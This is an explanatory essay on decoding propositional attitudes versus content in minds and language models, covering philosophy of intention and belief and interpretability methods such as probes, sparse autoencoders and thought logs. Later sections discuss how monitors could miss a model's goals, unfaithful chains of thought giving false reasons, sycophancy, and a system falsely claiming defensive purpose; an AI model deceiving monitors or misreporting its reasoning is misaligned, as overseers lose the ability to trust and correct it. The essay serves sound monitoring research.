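# Decoding what a mind is thinking about versus decoding whether it believes, imagines, rejects or intends it

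## What separates a concept, a thought and an attitude

Mind decoding means trying to work out what a brain or computer system is representing from measurements inside it. A decoder is any method that uses such measurements to produce a claim about what the mind represents or how it holds it. Most decoders built so far deal with content, meaning what a mental state is about. But what people do also depends on how they hold that content, such as by believing it, hoping for it or imagining it. Philosophers call this a propositional attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the usual form as "S A that P", as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Someone else may doubt or fear the same thing.

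Suppose four people are thinking about the same release of a pathogen in a city. A planner intends to carry it out, a novelist is writing a chapter about it, a defender at a health agency is modelling it to see where a defence would do the most good, and a sceptic is writing a paper arguing that it would fail. The four could also be copies of a language model, each working on one of these tasks. A decoder that output "pathogen, city, release" would be right about all four, but useless to anyone who wanted to stop only the planner.

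### From concepts to attitudes

Concepts, such as "pathogen" or "city", are components of thought. A concept stands for a thing or a kind and is neither true nor false by itself. Concepts combine into a proposition, which is what a full declarative sentence expresses, such as "the release causes an outbreak". An attitude is what the mind does with a proposition, such as believing, imagining, rejecting or intending it.

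Knowing which concepts are active doesn't settle the proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Arrangement matters as well as the missing word. Anyone who can think that the philosopher Mengzi repudiated his rival Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, and the concepts are the same both times. (Chalmers's pair is slightly untidy, because both phrases are commands, and a command already has something attitude-like about it. "The humans die" and "the humans do not die" make the same point more cleanly.)

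The attitude can also vary while the proposition stays the same. Chalmers notes that a system could hold "Australians are unsuccessful", a stand-in for any negative judgement about a group, as a goal, a belief, a probability or a supposition, with very different results. In the running case, where *p* is "the release causes an outbreak", the planner intends *p*, the novelist imagines it, the defender supposes it and the sceptic rejects it. Four real people would also differ in other ways. The novelist's characters have names, for example. But a decoder that relied on such details would fail on a novelist who wrote like an engineer.

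Whether a language model literally believes or intends anything is controversial. Chalmers avoids this question with a looser notion, the generalized propositional attitude, under which even a thermostat has a goal (70 degrees) and a representation of the current temperature. That notion is enough here to distinguish a system that has the release as its goal from one that merely models the release, without settling whether machines have minds.

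### One thought, judged or not

The classic argument that *p* is the same thing in all four minds goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. In a fragment from 1897, translated in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege separates grasping a thought from judging it: "We can think without making a judgement". A "thought" here is a proposition. Judging it means inwardly recognising that it is true, and asserting it means communicating that recognition.

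Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, named this the Frege point and showed how much ordinary reasoning depends on it. Take this argument:

1. If the pathogen gets out, the hospitals will fill up.
2. The pathogen has got out.
3. So the hospitals will fill up.

Someone can accept line 1 without claiming that anything got out, which is what line 2 asserts. Yet the argument works only if the "if" clause in line 1 and the whole of line 2 express the same thought (the change of tense is just English grammar). Otherwise the reasoner would be using the words in two different senses. So the reasoner has the same thought in both lines, but merely entertains it in line 1 and judges it true in line 2.

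Geach also looked for an ordinary expression that regularly marks a proposition as judged to be true, and found none. "It is true that" does not qualify, because it can also follow an "if", where it does not commit the speaker to the claim. Frege had to invent a special sign for the purpose. Decoders face a similar problem. If a decoder detects the concept "true" or "intend" alongside *p*, that concept may just be part of the thought's content. For example, the defender can think "the attacker intends to release it" without intending to release it.

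Geach suggested, without insisting on it, that judging may be the default, and that a thought stops being a judgment only when it becomes part of a larger thought. He used Spinoza's example of a boy whose mind is wholly occupied by a winged horse, who knows nothing to rule it out, and who therefore can't help assenting. Psychologists still debate a similar idea. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "Spinozan" theorists hold that people automatically believe a proposition when they encounter it and can reject it only afterwards, with effort, while "Cartesian" theorists hold that accepting and rejecting are similar, controlled processes. If the Spinozans are right, the novelist may believe each line for a moment, and a decoder that correctly detected that belief would give a badly misleading picture of the novelist.

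The "not" in the sceptic's thought isn't enough to identify the sceptic, because the planner often thinks "not" too, as in "the neighbours must not notice" or "the delivery must not be late". Even a "not" attached to *p* itself proves little. Someone can think "If the release does not cause an outbreak, I will try again", which contains the negation of *p*, without rejecting *p*.

For Frege and Geach, to reject *p* is simply to judge that not-*p*. A decoder would then have to find that "not" is attached to the right proposition and, separately, that the mind judges the result to be true. Frege's example is a murder inquiry in which, if the accused was not in Berlin, he did not commit the murder. Someone asks whether he was in Berlin, and the answer is no, so he did not commit it. If the "no" is a judgement that he was not in Berlin, this inference has the same form as the hospital argument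 and needs no second attitude.

Other philosophers treat rejection as an attitude of its own, a view called bilateralism. *A Paradox of Rejection* describes accepting and rejecting as equally strong and opposed, and both as different from suspending judgement. Incurvati and Schlöder (2017), in *Weak Rejection*, add cases that Frege's treatment handles badly. Asked whether X or Y will win an election, someone may reply "No, X or Y or Z will win". This rejects the claim that X or Y will win without calling it false, since X may well win. Sceptics about the release can likewise say that it would fail, or say only that nobody has shown it would work, in which case they may still be quite worried about it.

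### Which way the mind and the world should fit

Belief and intention differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down whatever ends up in the basket. The two lists could be identical. But as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) retells it, if a list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes the basket. A belief should match the world, like the detective's list, while the world should be changed to match an intention, as the basket is to match the shopper's list.

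An intelligence analyst's belief that a release is coming is like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, and a planner's intention to make the release is like the shopper's own list. Both lists can contain the same words, so telling them apart requires knowing what each person would do if the list and the purchases didn't match. The detective would correct the list, while the shopper would change the purchases.

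Direction of fit doesn't classify all four minds, though. If no release ever happens, the planner has failed and the analyst was wrong, but the novelist and the defender haven't failed or made a mistake. Imagining and supposing seem to have neither direction of fit.

Intention is also more than a strong desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits the philosopher Michael Bratman, among others, with stressing the element of commitment in it. The commitment can exist before any outward step, as when someone intends to write a book review and hasn't opened the book. That is the situation in which a decoder would be most valuable, because there is no behaviour yet to go on. (Some philosophers deny that the object of an intention is a proposition at all, since people intend *to do* things, and "I intend to go home" is hard to rephrase with a "that". So read "the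 planner intends *p*" as short for "the planner intends to bring *p* about".)

People keep their attitudes even when they aren't thinking about them, so the planner still intends the release while asleep. Philosophers call an attitude occurrent while it is active, and dispositional, or standing, while it is inactive but ready to become active. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of someone who wants to propose to a partner for months but isn't thinking about it most of that time. In a neural network, Chalmers locates occurrent attitudes in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and dispositional ones in the weights, the numbers set by training. A decoder that works on activations could therefore miss the planner's intention while the planner is reading train timetables, yet detect many thoughts of the attack in the sceptic.

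### Why the defender is the hardest case

Supposition is often a tool for if-then reasoning. In Chalmers's example, someone supposes that it is raining today, sees what follows, and concludes that if it is raining, the match is off. The defender reasons the same way over many more steps, supposing that an attacker starts at a certain point and working out what they would have to do next, what obstacle they would meet, and how they would get round it. The conclusion is also conditional, that if anyone tries this attack, this is where to stop them. A sloppy version is of little use, because it defends against a plan that no competent attacker would follow. So a good defender may need the full attack plan, correct and in the right order.

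The planner's reasoning begins with an intention and the defender's with a supposition, but every later step can be identical, including the obstacles and the ways around them. In that case, a reader who saw only the later steps couldn't tell whose reasoning it was. Enforcing a ban on planning an attack would still require telling the two apart.

The novelist is a little easier to distinguish. Zouhar, in *Frege on Fiction*, reads Frege as keeping judgement out of fiction: the sentences of a novel express thoughts, but the question of their truth doesn't come up. (If a proposition has to be true or false, a strict reader might say that the novelist doesn't quite share *p* with the others. The novelist still grasps the same thought, so a decoder for content would still pick it up.) A plot doesn't have to work in real life, so a chapter that skips a step may be no worse for it. That gives a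 decoder some evidence, though not much, since some novelists do careful research and some planners are incompetent. The sceptic needs the plan too, at least up to the step where it fails.

### What a decoder has to work with

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a text, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position in the text. In a large language model, that list can have ten thousand entries or more. The network's weights stay the same for every input, while its activations change with every word. When researchers decode a human brain, they use recordings of brain activity instead of activations.

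A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from a network's activations. To build one for "cat", the researcher runs many pictures through the network, some with cats and some without, and records the activation *a* for each. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in *a* by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "cat" if the total, *w·a + b*, is above zero. Training adjusts the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* until the outputs match the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on new pictures. Training and testing both require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which pictures contain cats.

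A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change an internal state and see what changes downstream. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to recover the state of the board from its activations, including whether there was a black tile on square e4. When an intervention alters the activation to correspond to a white tile on e4, the network makes moves that suit a white tile better than a black one. This is much better evidence that the network uses the information than the probe alone provides, because changing the internal state changed the network's moves.

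There is good evidence that decoders can identify concepts. Anthropic researchers found a pattern in the activations of their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The match is imperfect, since other bridges can also activate the pattern. Decoders have also recovered propositions, such as "There is a black tile on e4", at least in small artificial worlds. Feng and colleagues trained separate probes for names and countries, plus one that matches each name to its country, and so recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

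Decoding attitudes is much less certain. Chalmers, who would like to log every important attitude of an AI system as it runs, judged in 2025 that probing suits belief-like attitudes but does not obviously extend to goals. One obstacle is ground truth. Anyone can see what is on e4 of an Othello board, but to train a probe for intention, a researcher needs both minds that intend the release and minds that only suppose it, and must be able to tell them apart without the probe.

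## The view that attitudes are inner states a decoder could log

A decoder can recover attitudes only if they correspond to something inside the mind. The representational theory of mind holds that they involve representations, which are internal symbols or patterns that stand for things. On this view, to believe *p* is to have a representation that means *p* and to use it the way minds use beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a version in which the representations are sentences in an innate "language of thought".

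The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this view with a robot that stores a sentence, in machine language, giving the chemical formula for water. To believe what the sentence says, the robot must also be ready to use it, for example to answer a question about what water is made of or to work out how to get something it wants. Philosophers then say the sentence is in the robot's "belief box". A sentence that the robot tried to make true would be in its "desire box".

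In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) trace the belief box to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer in 1981 and credit Fodor with developing it. They dislike the metaphor because it suggests that a mind keeps all its beliefs in one place, but they argue that its real purpose is to separate the attitude from the representation. Anyone who can believe *p* can also deny it, hope for it or want it. This would be a strange coincidence if each attitude had its own stock of representations, but it would be expected if the attitudes were different relations to the same stock.

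In the running example, *p* is "the release causes an outbreak". The planner would have *p* in something like a desire box, and the sceptic would have not-*p* in the belief box. The novelist and the defender are harder to place because they neither believe *p* nor want it to be true.

### Marks or boxes

A child who talks into a banana as if it were a telephone doesn't usually come to believe that bananas are telephones. In *Pretense and Representation*, Leslie (1987) asked why. If "this banana is a telephone" were an ordinary representation, it would corrupt what the child knows about both objects, and more pretending would do more damage.

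Leslie's answer is that the mind copies an ordinary representation and puts the copy inside something like quotation marks. Someone can report that John said "The king of France is bald" without implying that France has a king. Similarly, the marks "decouple" the copy from its normal causes and effects, while the original works as usual. The full representation also includes an agent and a relation, as in *I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea"*. Conclusions drawn from the copy stay in quotation marks, so when the child tips up the cup and concludes "this table is wet", the child doesn't try to dry the table.

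Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, instead add a third box, the "Possible World Box". It holds representations of what the world would be like if some assumption were true, whether or not the person believes it or wants it to be true. They apply it to an experiment in which a child pretends to fill two toy cups, and the experimenter then turns one upside down. When asked which cup is empty, two-year-olds point to the overturned one, although both have been empty all along.

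In this account, the premise of the game goes into the Possible World Box first. The child's beliefs go in too, but a mechanism called the UpDater changes or removes those that conflict with the premise. The UpDater also revises the child's beliefs when the child learns something new. The child's ordinary inference processes then use the contents of the box to produce the conclusion that the upturned cup is empty. Representations in the box are in the same code as beliefs, so "the cup is empty" has the same form whether the child believes it or is only playing.

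### What a decoder would find under each design

Leslie's design also uses a single code for content, so under both designs a content decoder trained on belief should also work on pretence. For example, a decoder trained on people who believed that a cup was empty should work on people who were only pretending that it was.

If the mind uses marks, the attitude is part of the representation, and a probe could learn to detect it as it learns to detect "cup". If the mind uses boxes, the representation is the same whatever the attitude, so a probe trained on the representation alone cannot detect the attitude. Researchers would have to find out which box the representation is in.

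Detecting which box a state is in may or may not be easy. Nichols and Stich stress that putting two states in the same box means only that they share an important cluster of causal properties, not that they share a place in the brain. If a brain happened to keep its pretences in a separate region, their location would reveal the attitude. Otherwise researchers would have to follow each representation and observe its effects.

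Interventions could also show whether the mind uses marks or boxes. If it uses marks, deleting them from a pretend representation should turn it into a belief, and the child should start to treat the banana as a real telephone. This intervention would be impossible if the mind uses boxes, because the representation would contain no marks to delete.

Even if there are marks, Leslie puts them on pretences and leaves beliefs unmarked, whereas Frege's sign marks judgements. A decoder would therefore have to infer belief from the absence of a mark. Whenever it failed to detect the mark on something a novelist was imagining, it would record that the novelist believed it.

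Neither design, as it stands, separates the planner from the defender. Nichols and Stich are inclined to think that people also use the Possible World Box for conditional planning and for reasoning about hypothetical situations. If so, a planner comparing options uses the same box as a defender modelling an attack, and its contents may be the same in both cases. The difference would be in the desires that prompted the reasoning, so a decoder that read only the Possible World Box would miss it.

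### Chalmers's proposal for a thought log

The idea of working out all of someone's attitudes from the physical facts is older than modern neural networks. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and nothing yet about his mind. The task, which Lewis called radical interpretation, was to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. (Donald Davidson, who had named the project a year earlier, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour.)

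Nobody could do this for a real Karl, because nobody has that much information about a brain. Chalmers points out that researchers are much closer to having it for an artificial network. They can record its weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and find out what it would do under different conditions. He calls the resulting task computational interpretation, which means solving for the system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts and any relevant facts about the environment.

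The practical goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. Chalmers gives a small example from chess. The first entry is a goal, to win the game. Next comes a judgement, held with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. This leads to a new goal, to move the queen to f8, and then to the move itself. A similar log for the running case might contain these entries:

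| Mind | Entry about *p* | Another entry |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Goal: *p* | Judge: this step would help bring about *p* |
| Novelist | Imagine: *p* | Goal: finish the chapter |
| Defender | Suppose: *p* | Goal: find the best place for a defence |
| Sceptic | Judge (credence 0.05): *p* | Goal: finish the paper |

A log like this would show the attitude, which "pathogen, city, release" leaves out. Chalmers would also like to add "reason logging", which links each attitude to the earlier attitudes that led to it. This would help most in distinguishing the planner from the defender, whose middle steps can be identical, because the defender's steps would lead back to "Goal: find the best place for a defence" and the planner's to "Goal: *p*".

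Chalmers argues that such a log is possible. His argument is roughly that if philosophers and scientists one day had a complete theory of what makes a state a belief or a desire with a certain content, and knew all the computational facts about a system, they should be able to work out its attitudes. He admits that no such theory exists, although there are many partial ones, which mostly appeal to what a state carries information about and how the system uses it. He expects the project to take decades.

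This argument depends heavily on the missing theory. Complete access to a network gives researchers a huge quantity of numbers, none of them labelled "goal", so they need an account of what makes a state a goal before they can look for one.

### How far current methods get

Chalmers assesses four methods that researchers already use, and finds that each falls short in a different way.

Causal tracing is a method for finding the activations behind a particular fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer before the output, which is obviously important, a middle layer mattered most.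 By altering that layer, researchers could make the model say the tower was in Rome, and it would even advise people to fly there to see it. But the edit was fragile. When given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower".

The method handles one fact at a time, and researchers present it as a way to find knowledge or belief. Chalmers suggests they might extend it to goals by tracing sentences such as "My goal is that ...". But a model writing a villain's speech would produce the same sentence, so tracing it might show only how the model writes about goals.

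Ordinary probes are similarly restricted. Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes on a network that processed text about a miniature world, and recovered facts such as whether a key was in a chest. The labels for these probes record what is true in that world and contain no information about any desires the network might have.

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, and can rebuild the activation from that list. The largest one that Anthropic researchers used on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. The researchers worked out what each unit stood for from the text and pictures that activated it. They found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern this way.

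The method is impressive but incomplete at identifying concepts. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them, and just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own units. Chalmers thinks the method could produce a log of concepts. There are far too many propositions for each to have its own unit, so something else would have to combine the concepts into propositions.

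It is also unclear whether any units correspond to attitudes. Chalmers discusses a unit for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters the user. Someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so the unit may detect a habit, a topic or an aim. A unit labelled "attack planning" would be ambiguous in the same way, and the aim is what matters to anyone trying to stop the planner.

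Chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer, come closest to a log in form. They are already in sentences and sometimes include goals and probabilities. But Miles Turpin and colleagues found that they often give false reasons for a model's answer, and they may also leave out important attitudes. If a planner writes "I am only modelling this for defence", a decoder should be able to check that claim using evidence from outside the chain of thought.

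### Propositions without attitudes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) made the most direct attempt to move from decoding concepts to decoding propositions, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They used short passages about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. When a language model with 13 billion parameters was given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", they aimed to recover both facts from its activations.

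Simple probes find the words. The probe for countries, for example, has a direction *u* for each country and computes the dot product *u·Z* with the activation *Z*. It returns the country with the largest value, or no country if no value exceeds a threshold. The probes produce a list containing Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, but the list doesn't show who lives where.

For that, the method relies on an earlier finding that an activation is roughly the sum of two parts:

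*Z*(Alice) = *f*(Alice) + *b*₀  
*Z*(Laos) = *g*(Laos) + *c*₀

*f* and *g* carry the word's meaning, while *b*₀ and *c*₀ act as matching tags. Bob and Peru have a different pair, *b*₁ and *c*₁. To learn which tags match, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two pairs, which cut the model's accuracy on who lived where to chance. They then shifted the activation for a name in one direction and the activation for a country in another, and measured whether this restored the right answers. The combinations that worked revealed a "binding subspace", a small set of directions that carries the tags. Each country is paired with the name whose tag best matches its own.

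A probe can sometimes succeed by doing the combining itself, so the researchers tested whether the model uses these tags. When they swapped two people's tags, using just 50 of the 5,120 dimensions, the model's answers about those people swapped too. This also worked for a third person, although the researchers had found those 50 dimensions using passages about only two people.

The probes recovered all six facts in 97% of passages written in simple template sentences, 55% of passages that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short stories, and 26% of Spanish translations. They still recovered most individual facts in the stories and translations. The average overlap between recovered and true facts (shared facts divided by all facts on either list) was 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the translations.

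The probes also worked when the model's answers were wrong. When the instruction "Always answer the opposite" preceded the template passages, questioning the model gave an overlap of 0.49, while the probes stayed at 0.99. This is among the best evidence that a decoder could log attitudes, because the probes' readings of the model's internal states were more accurate than its answers.

But the probes output only a pair such as (Alice, Laos), with nothing to mark an attitude. The type of the second item determines the verb, so any country means "lives in". If Alice wanted to live in Laos, or had only imagined living there, the output could at best be the same pair. The training passages stated every fact outright, so the probes were never trained to distinguish a fact from a wish or a supposition.

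Feng and colleagues describe the recovered propositions as the model's beliefs about the passage. That description is reasonable, but the people in the passages were invented. The probes recovered what the model represented as true in the story, and they presumably wouldn't distinguish a chapter by the novelist from a news report.

Later work has tested other ways of recovering who did what. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes another binding subspace for monitoring and reports that its structure survives when some facts are removed or reordered. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied a monitoring method that turns part of a model's activations into a list of words the model is likely to output. They worried that "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" would produce the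 same list.

The test used three models and sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, in which either could be the one who acted. From the full activations, a probe could tell who had acted about 98% of the time. From the part that produces the word list, it was right 57% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and this was no better than from a random part of the same size. So the information was in the models, but a monitor that used the word list would miss it.

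The 98% accuracy comes from probes trained and tested on the same pair of people. When the researchers trained probes on some pairs and tested them on another, accuracy at the same position in the sentence fell to 28%, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the drop below chance to their test set-up. Still, real conversations constantly involve new people in new roles, so a monitor would need a probe that works on pairs it wasn't trained on.

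Whether these methods can extend to attitudes depends partly on whether networks use marks or boxes. If a network marks its suppositions, the mark is one more item to bind, and a future probe might output (suppose, *p*) much as this one outputs (Alice, Laos). Chalmers similarly suggests that a sparse autoencoder could find a feature for an attitude and another method could bind it to a proposition. If networks use boxes, there may be no such item, and better binding probes would only recover *p* more accurately.

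### Whether beliefs and goals are the right units

A more basic objection is that neural networks may not contain anything much like beliefs and goals. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that these are crude categories from folk psychology, the everyday way of explaining people. Propositions may also be the wrong units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view that people store some beliefs in a more map-like form. Moving a mountain on a map changes both its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis, though the map has no separate sentence for either. If beliefs are stored this way, a decoder that logged them as sentences would have to translate them, and its designers would have to decide how many sentences to use.

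Chalmers replies by appealing to generalized attitudes, the same notion that lets him say a thermostat has a goal. These attitudes can have map-like contents, and researchers can replace "belief" and "desire" with better categories as they are discovered. He doesn't claim that networks run on a language of thought, or that attitudes always give the best explanation. He says an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but may be too complicated for people to follow and may not show *why* a system acted as it did.

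A complete log might also be endless, because anyone who believes *p* arguably believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers would log only active attitudes, or the most significant ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a more principled limit, on which only what a mind has stored is literally a belief, and not what it could work out. Someone who has stored "there are eight planets" can infer that there are fewer than 127, but should take slightly longer to agree to that than to the stored sentence.

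Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can also account for people who seem to half-believe something. In an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a mother insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but is suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer about what she believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think she has contradictory beliefs in separate stores, and that different processes use different stores. A log could record both beliefs, but it would also have to record which guides what she says and which guides what she does. The same would apply to a system that sincerely described itself as a defender while other parts of it worked towards the release.

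Generalized attitudes make thought logging easier to defend but weaken the argument for it. The belief box gave a reason to expect a definite fact about each attitude, which a good enough decoder could find. Generalized attitudes guarantee only that some description in terms of goals and models will be useful. Two researchers who disagreed about whether a system had *p* as a goal or was merely supposing it would still need a way to settle the matter.

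Whatever else is different about AI, Chalmers expects a system with a goal to take actions that, according to its own model of the world, will bring the goal about. So if the entry "Goal: *p*" is correct, the system should go ahead if the defences failed and the way to a release were open, while a system that was only supposing *p* should not. Nobody could safely test this on a human planner, but researchers can test a network by running a copy in a simulation, provided that the copy behaves there as it would in the real world.

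## The view that an attitude is a role played over time

Running a copy of a system to see whether it goes ahead with a release is a way to find out what its states do. Functionalists think this is the right thing to look for, because they hold that a state is an intention, a belief or a supposition because of its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it goes on to cause. If chess players lose a bishop, they can use a salt cellar instead. It counts as a bishop because of how they move it, so a photograph of the board wouldn't show whether it was one.

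The planner and the defender can go through identical middle steps. Suppose both are working out how to get past the same obstacle, and it turns out to be impassable. The planner starts looking for another target, while the defender records that the obstacle holds and stops there. For a functionalist, differences like this make the shared step part of an intention for the planner and part of a supposition for the defender.

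### What an intention does

Bratman (1987) gave the best-known account of this role in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which treats intentions as parts of plans that shape later reasoning. Someone who intends to cook pasta on Saturday is under pressure to find the means, such as buying the ingredients, and this may lead to a further intention to go to the shop. An intention also rules out options that conflict with it. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani describes someone who has bought train tickets to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. By default, the traveller ignores anything that clashes with the trip rather than reconsidering it, but a good enough concert may reopen the question.

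The defender also searches for means and rules out options, but only inside the model. The planner's search also constrains what the planner does in real life. The planner needs real materials and a free week, and so has to turn down a holiday in that week, whereas the defender can model an attack on the fourteenth and still take that day off. If a colleague suggests a different scenario, the defender can easily switch, while the planner would want a reason.

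Even a complete list of the planner's beliefs and desires could leave out the intention. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. If two dates suit the planner equally well, the planner's earlier beliefs and desires don't determine which one the planner has picked.

These are typical effects of an intention, but any of them can be missing. *On Not Getting Out of Bed* argues that people can irrationally fail to act even on an intention to do something now. A planner who stays in bed on the day may have intended the release all along, so one missing effect wouldn't show that someone lacked the intention.

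Plans also have gaps. Cariani notes that someone can intend to buy cheese without planning to buy any particular number of grams, or intend to do several things without having settled the order. The planner may therefore intend the release with no date, place or method in mind, while the defender has a complete attack plan on the screen. A decoder that used detailed plans as the sign of intention would attribute the intention to the defender instead of the planner.

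Many intentions have conditions, often unspoken. A planner might intend to go ahead only if the guards leave. The defender's model might contain almost the same sentence, "If the guards leave, the attacker goes in." If the guards never leave, the planner and the defender may never behave differently, so even a perfect record of their behavior wouldn't distinguish them. They differ in what each would have done if the guards had left.

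### Belief as a set of dispositions

Dispositionalists give a similar account of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version. Roughly, to believe *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if *p* were true, and to desire *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring *p* about if your beliefs were true. Each definition mentions the other attitude, so an observer has to work out both together. For example, someone who leaves the city may believe that a release is coming and want to live, or may just want a holiday.

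On Eric Schwitzgebel's view, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain it, an attitude consists of dispositions not only to act but also to have other mental states and conscious experiences. The sceptic's rejection of *p* would then consist of dispositions such as being ready to bet against an outbreak, to conclude that the hospitals will cope, and to feel surprised if they don't. A sceptic who argued against *p* in print but stockpiled masks would have only some of these dispositions.

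Schwitzgebel treats such people, including the mother, as borderline cases. A decoder that could output only "believes" or "doesn't believe" would misdescribe them either way. Intentions can be borderline too, as when someone has begun looking for means but is still considering options that would rule out the release.

On Schwitzgebel's account, a machine without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer, however much it behaved like a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief don't require conscious experience. Whichever view is right, the machine's dispositions to act matter most to someone trying to prevent a release.

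### What a probe leaves untested

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property *Z*, such as whether a word is a noun. The activations must carry information about *Z*, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent *Z*, for example by representing a noun as a verb.

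A successful probe establishes only the first condition. Harding measures the information with a standard formula:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation *h* is known. If a probe predicts *Z* well on new inputs, *I* must be fairly high. But the formula gives zero for a single activation taken alone, because something that never varies can't reduce uncertainty. An activation is informative only as one of a range of possible activations, and relative to some way of decoding them, so testing even the first condition takes many inputs.

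To test the second condition, researchers have to alter an activation so that probes become less certain about *Z*, while probes for other properties give much the same answers as before. The network's output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children", and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was", the researchers have disturbed something else.

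The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and researchers suspect this is because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. They would push the activation towards "noun" and see whether the model became more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not require the misrepresentation condition, and it also objects to tying a general account of representation to particular tasks, as Harding's account does.

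Harding's conditions leave a bigger gap for anyone who wants to decode attitudes, because they concern how parts of a network represent properties of its input. Harding explicitly sets aside what the system as a whole represents. If *Z* is "the user intends a release", a model that refuses to help attackers could pass all three tests for *Z* because it detects the user's intention and acts on it. Passing would show that the model represents the user's intention, but not that the model itself intends a release. To find the model's own intention, researchers would have to ask what its actions are for.

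### A definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can apply to both people and machines. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome *o* by doing *a* if some other act *a*′ would be just as good for the agent, provided that *a*′ was also certain to cause *o*. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

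Their work builds on a more formal definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent an agent's beliefs as a set of causal models, each with a probability. A causal model is a set of equations describing how some variables depend on others. They represent the agent's preferences as utilities, which are numbers for how good each possible world would be.

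Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of doing *a*, meaning the utility of the result under each model, weighted by that model's probability. Let EU(*a*′, *X* fixed) be the expected utility of doing *a*′ while the variables in *X* keep the values that *a* would have given them. Then the agent intends to affect the outcomes *O* by doing *a* if and only if there is a set of outcomes *O*′, containing *O*, for which both of these hold:

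1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, *O*′ fixed) for at least one alternative *a*′.
2. EU(*a*) > EU(*a*′, *S* fixed) for every alternative *a*′ and every smaller set *S* inside *O*′.

Under the first condition, the agent no longer needs *a* once *O*′ is secure. The second excludes side effects by requiring *O*′ to be as small as possible. The empty set counts as a smaller set, so the agent must also prefer *a* when nothing is fixed. The alternatives to *a* come from a "reference set", which may contain every other act or only some, such as doing nothing.

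An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result that follows. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular result only if it is the best of the results the agent thinks the act might produce.

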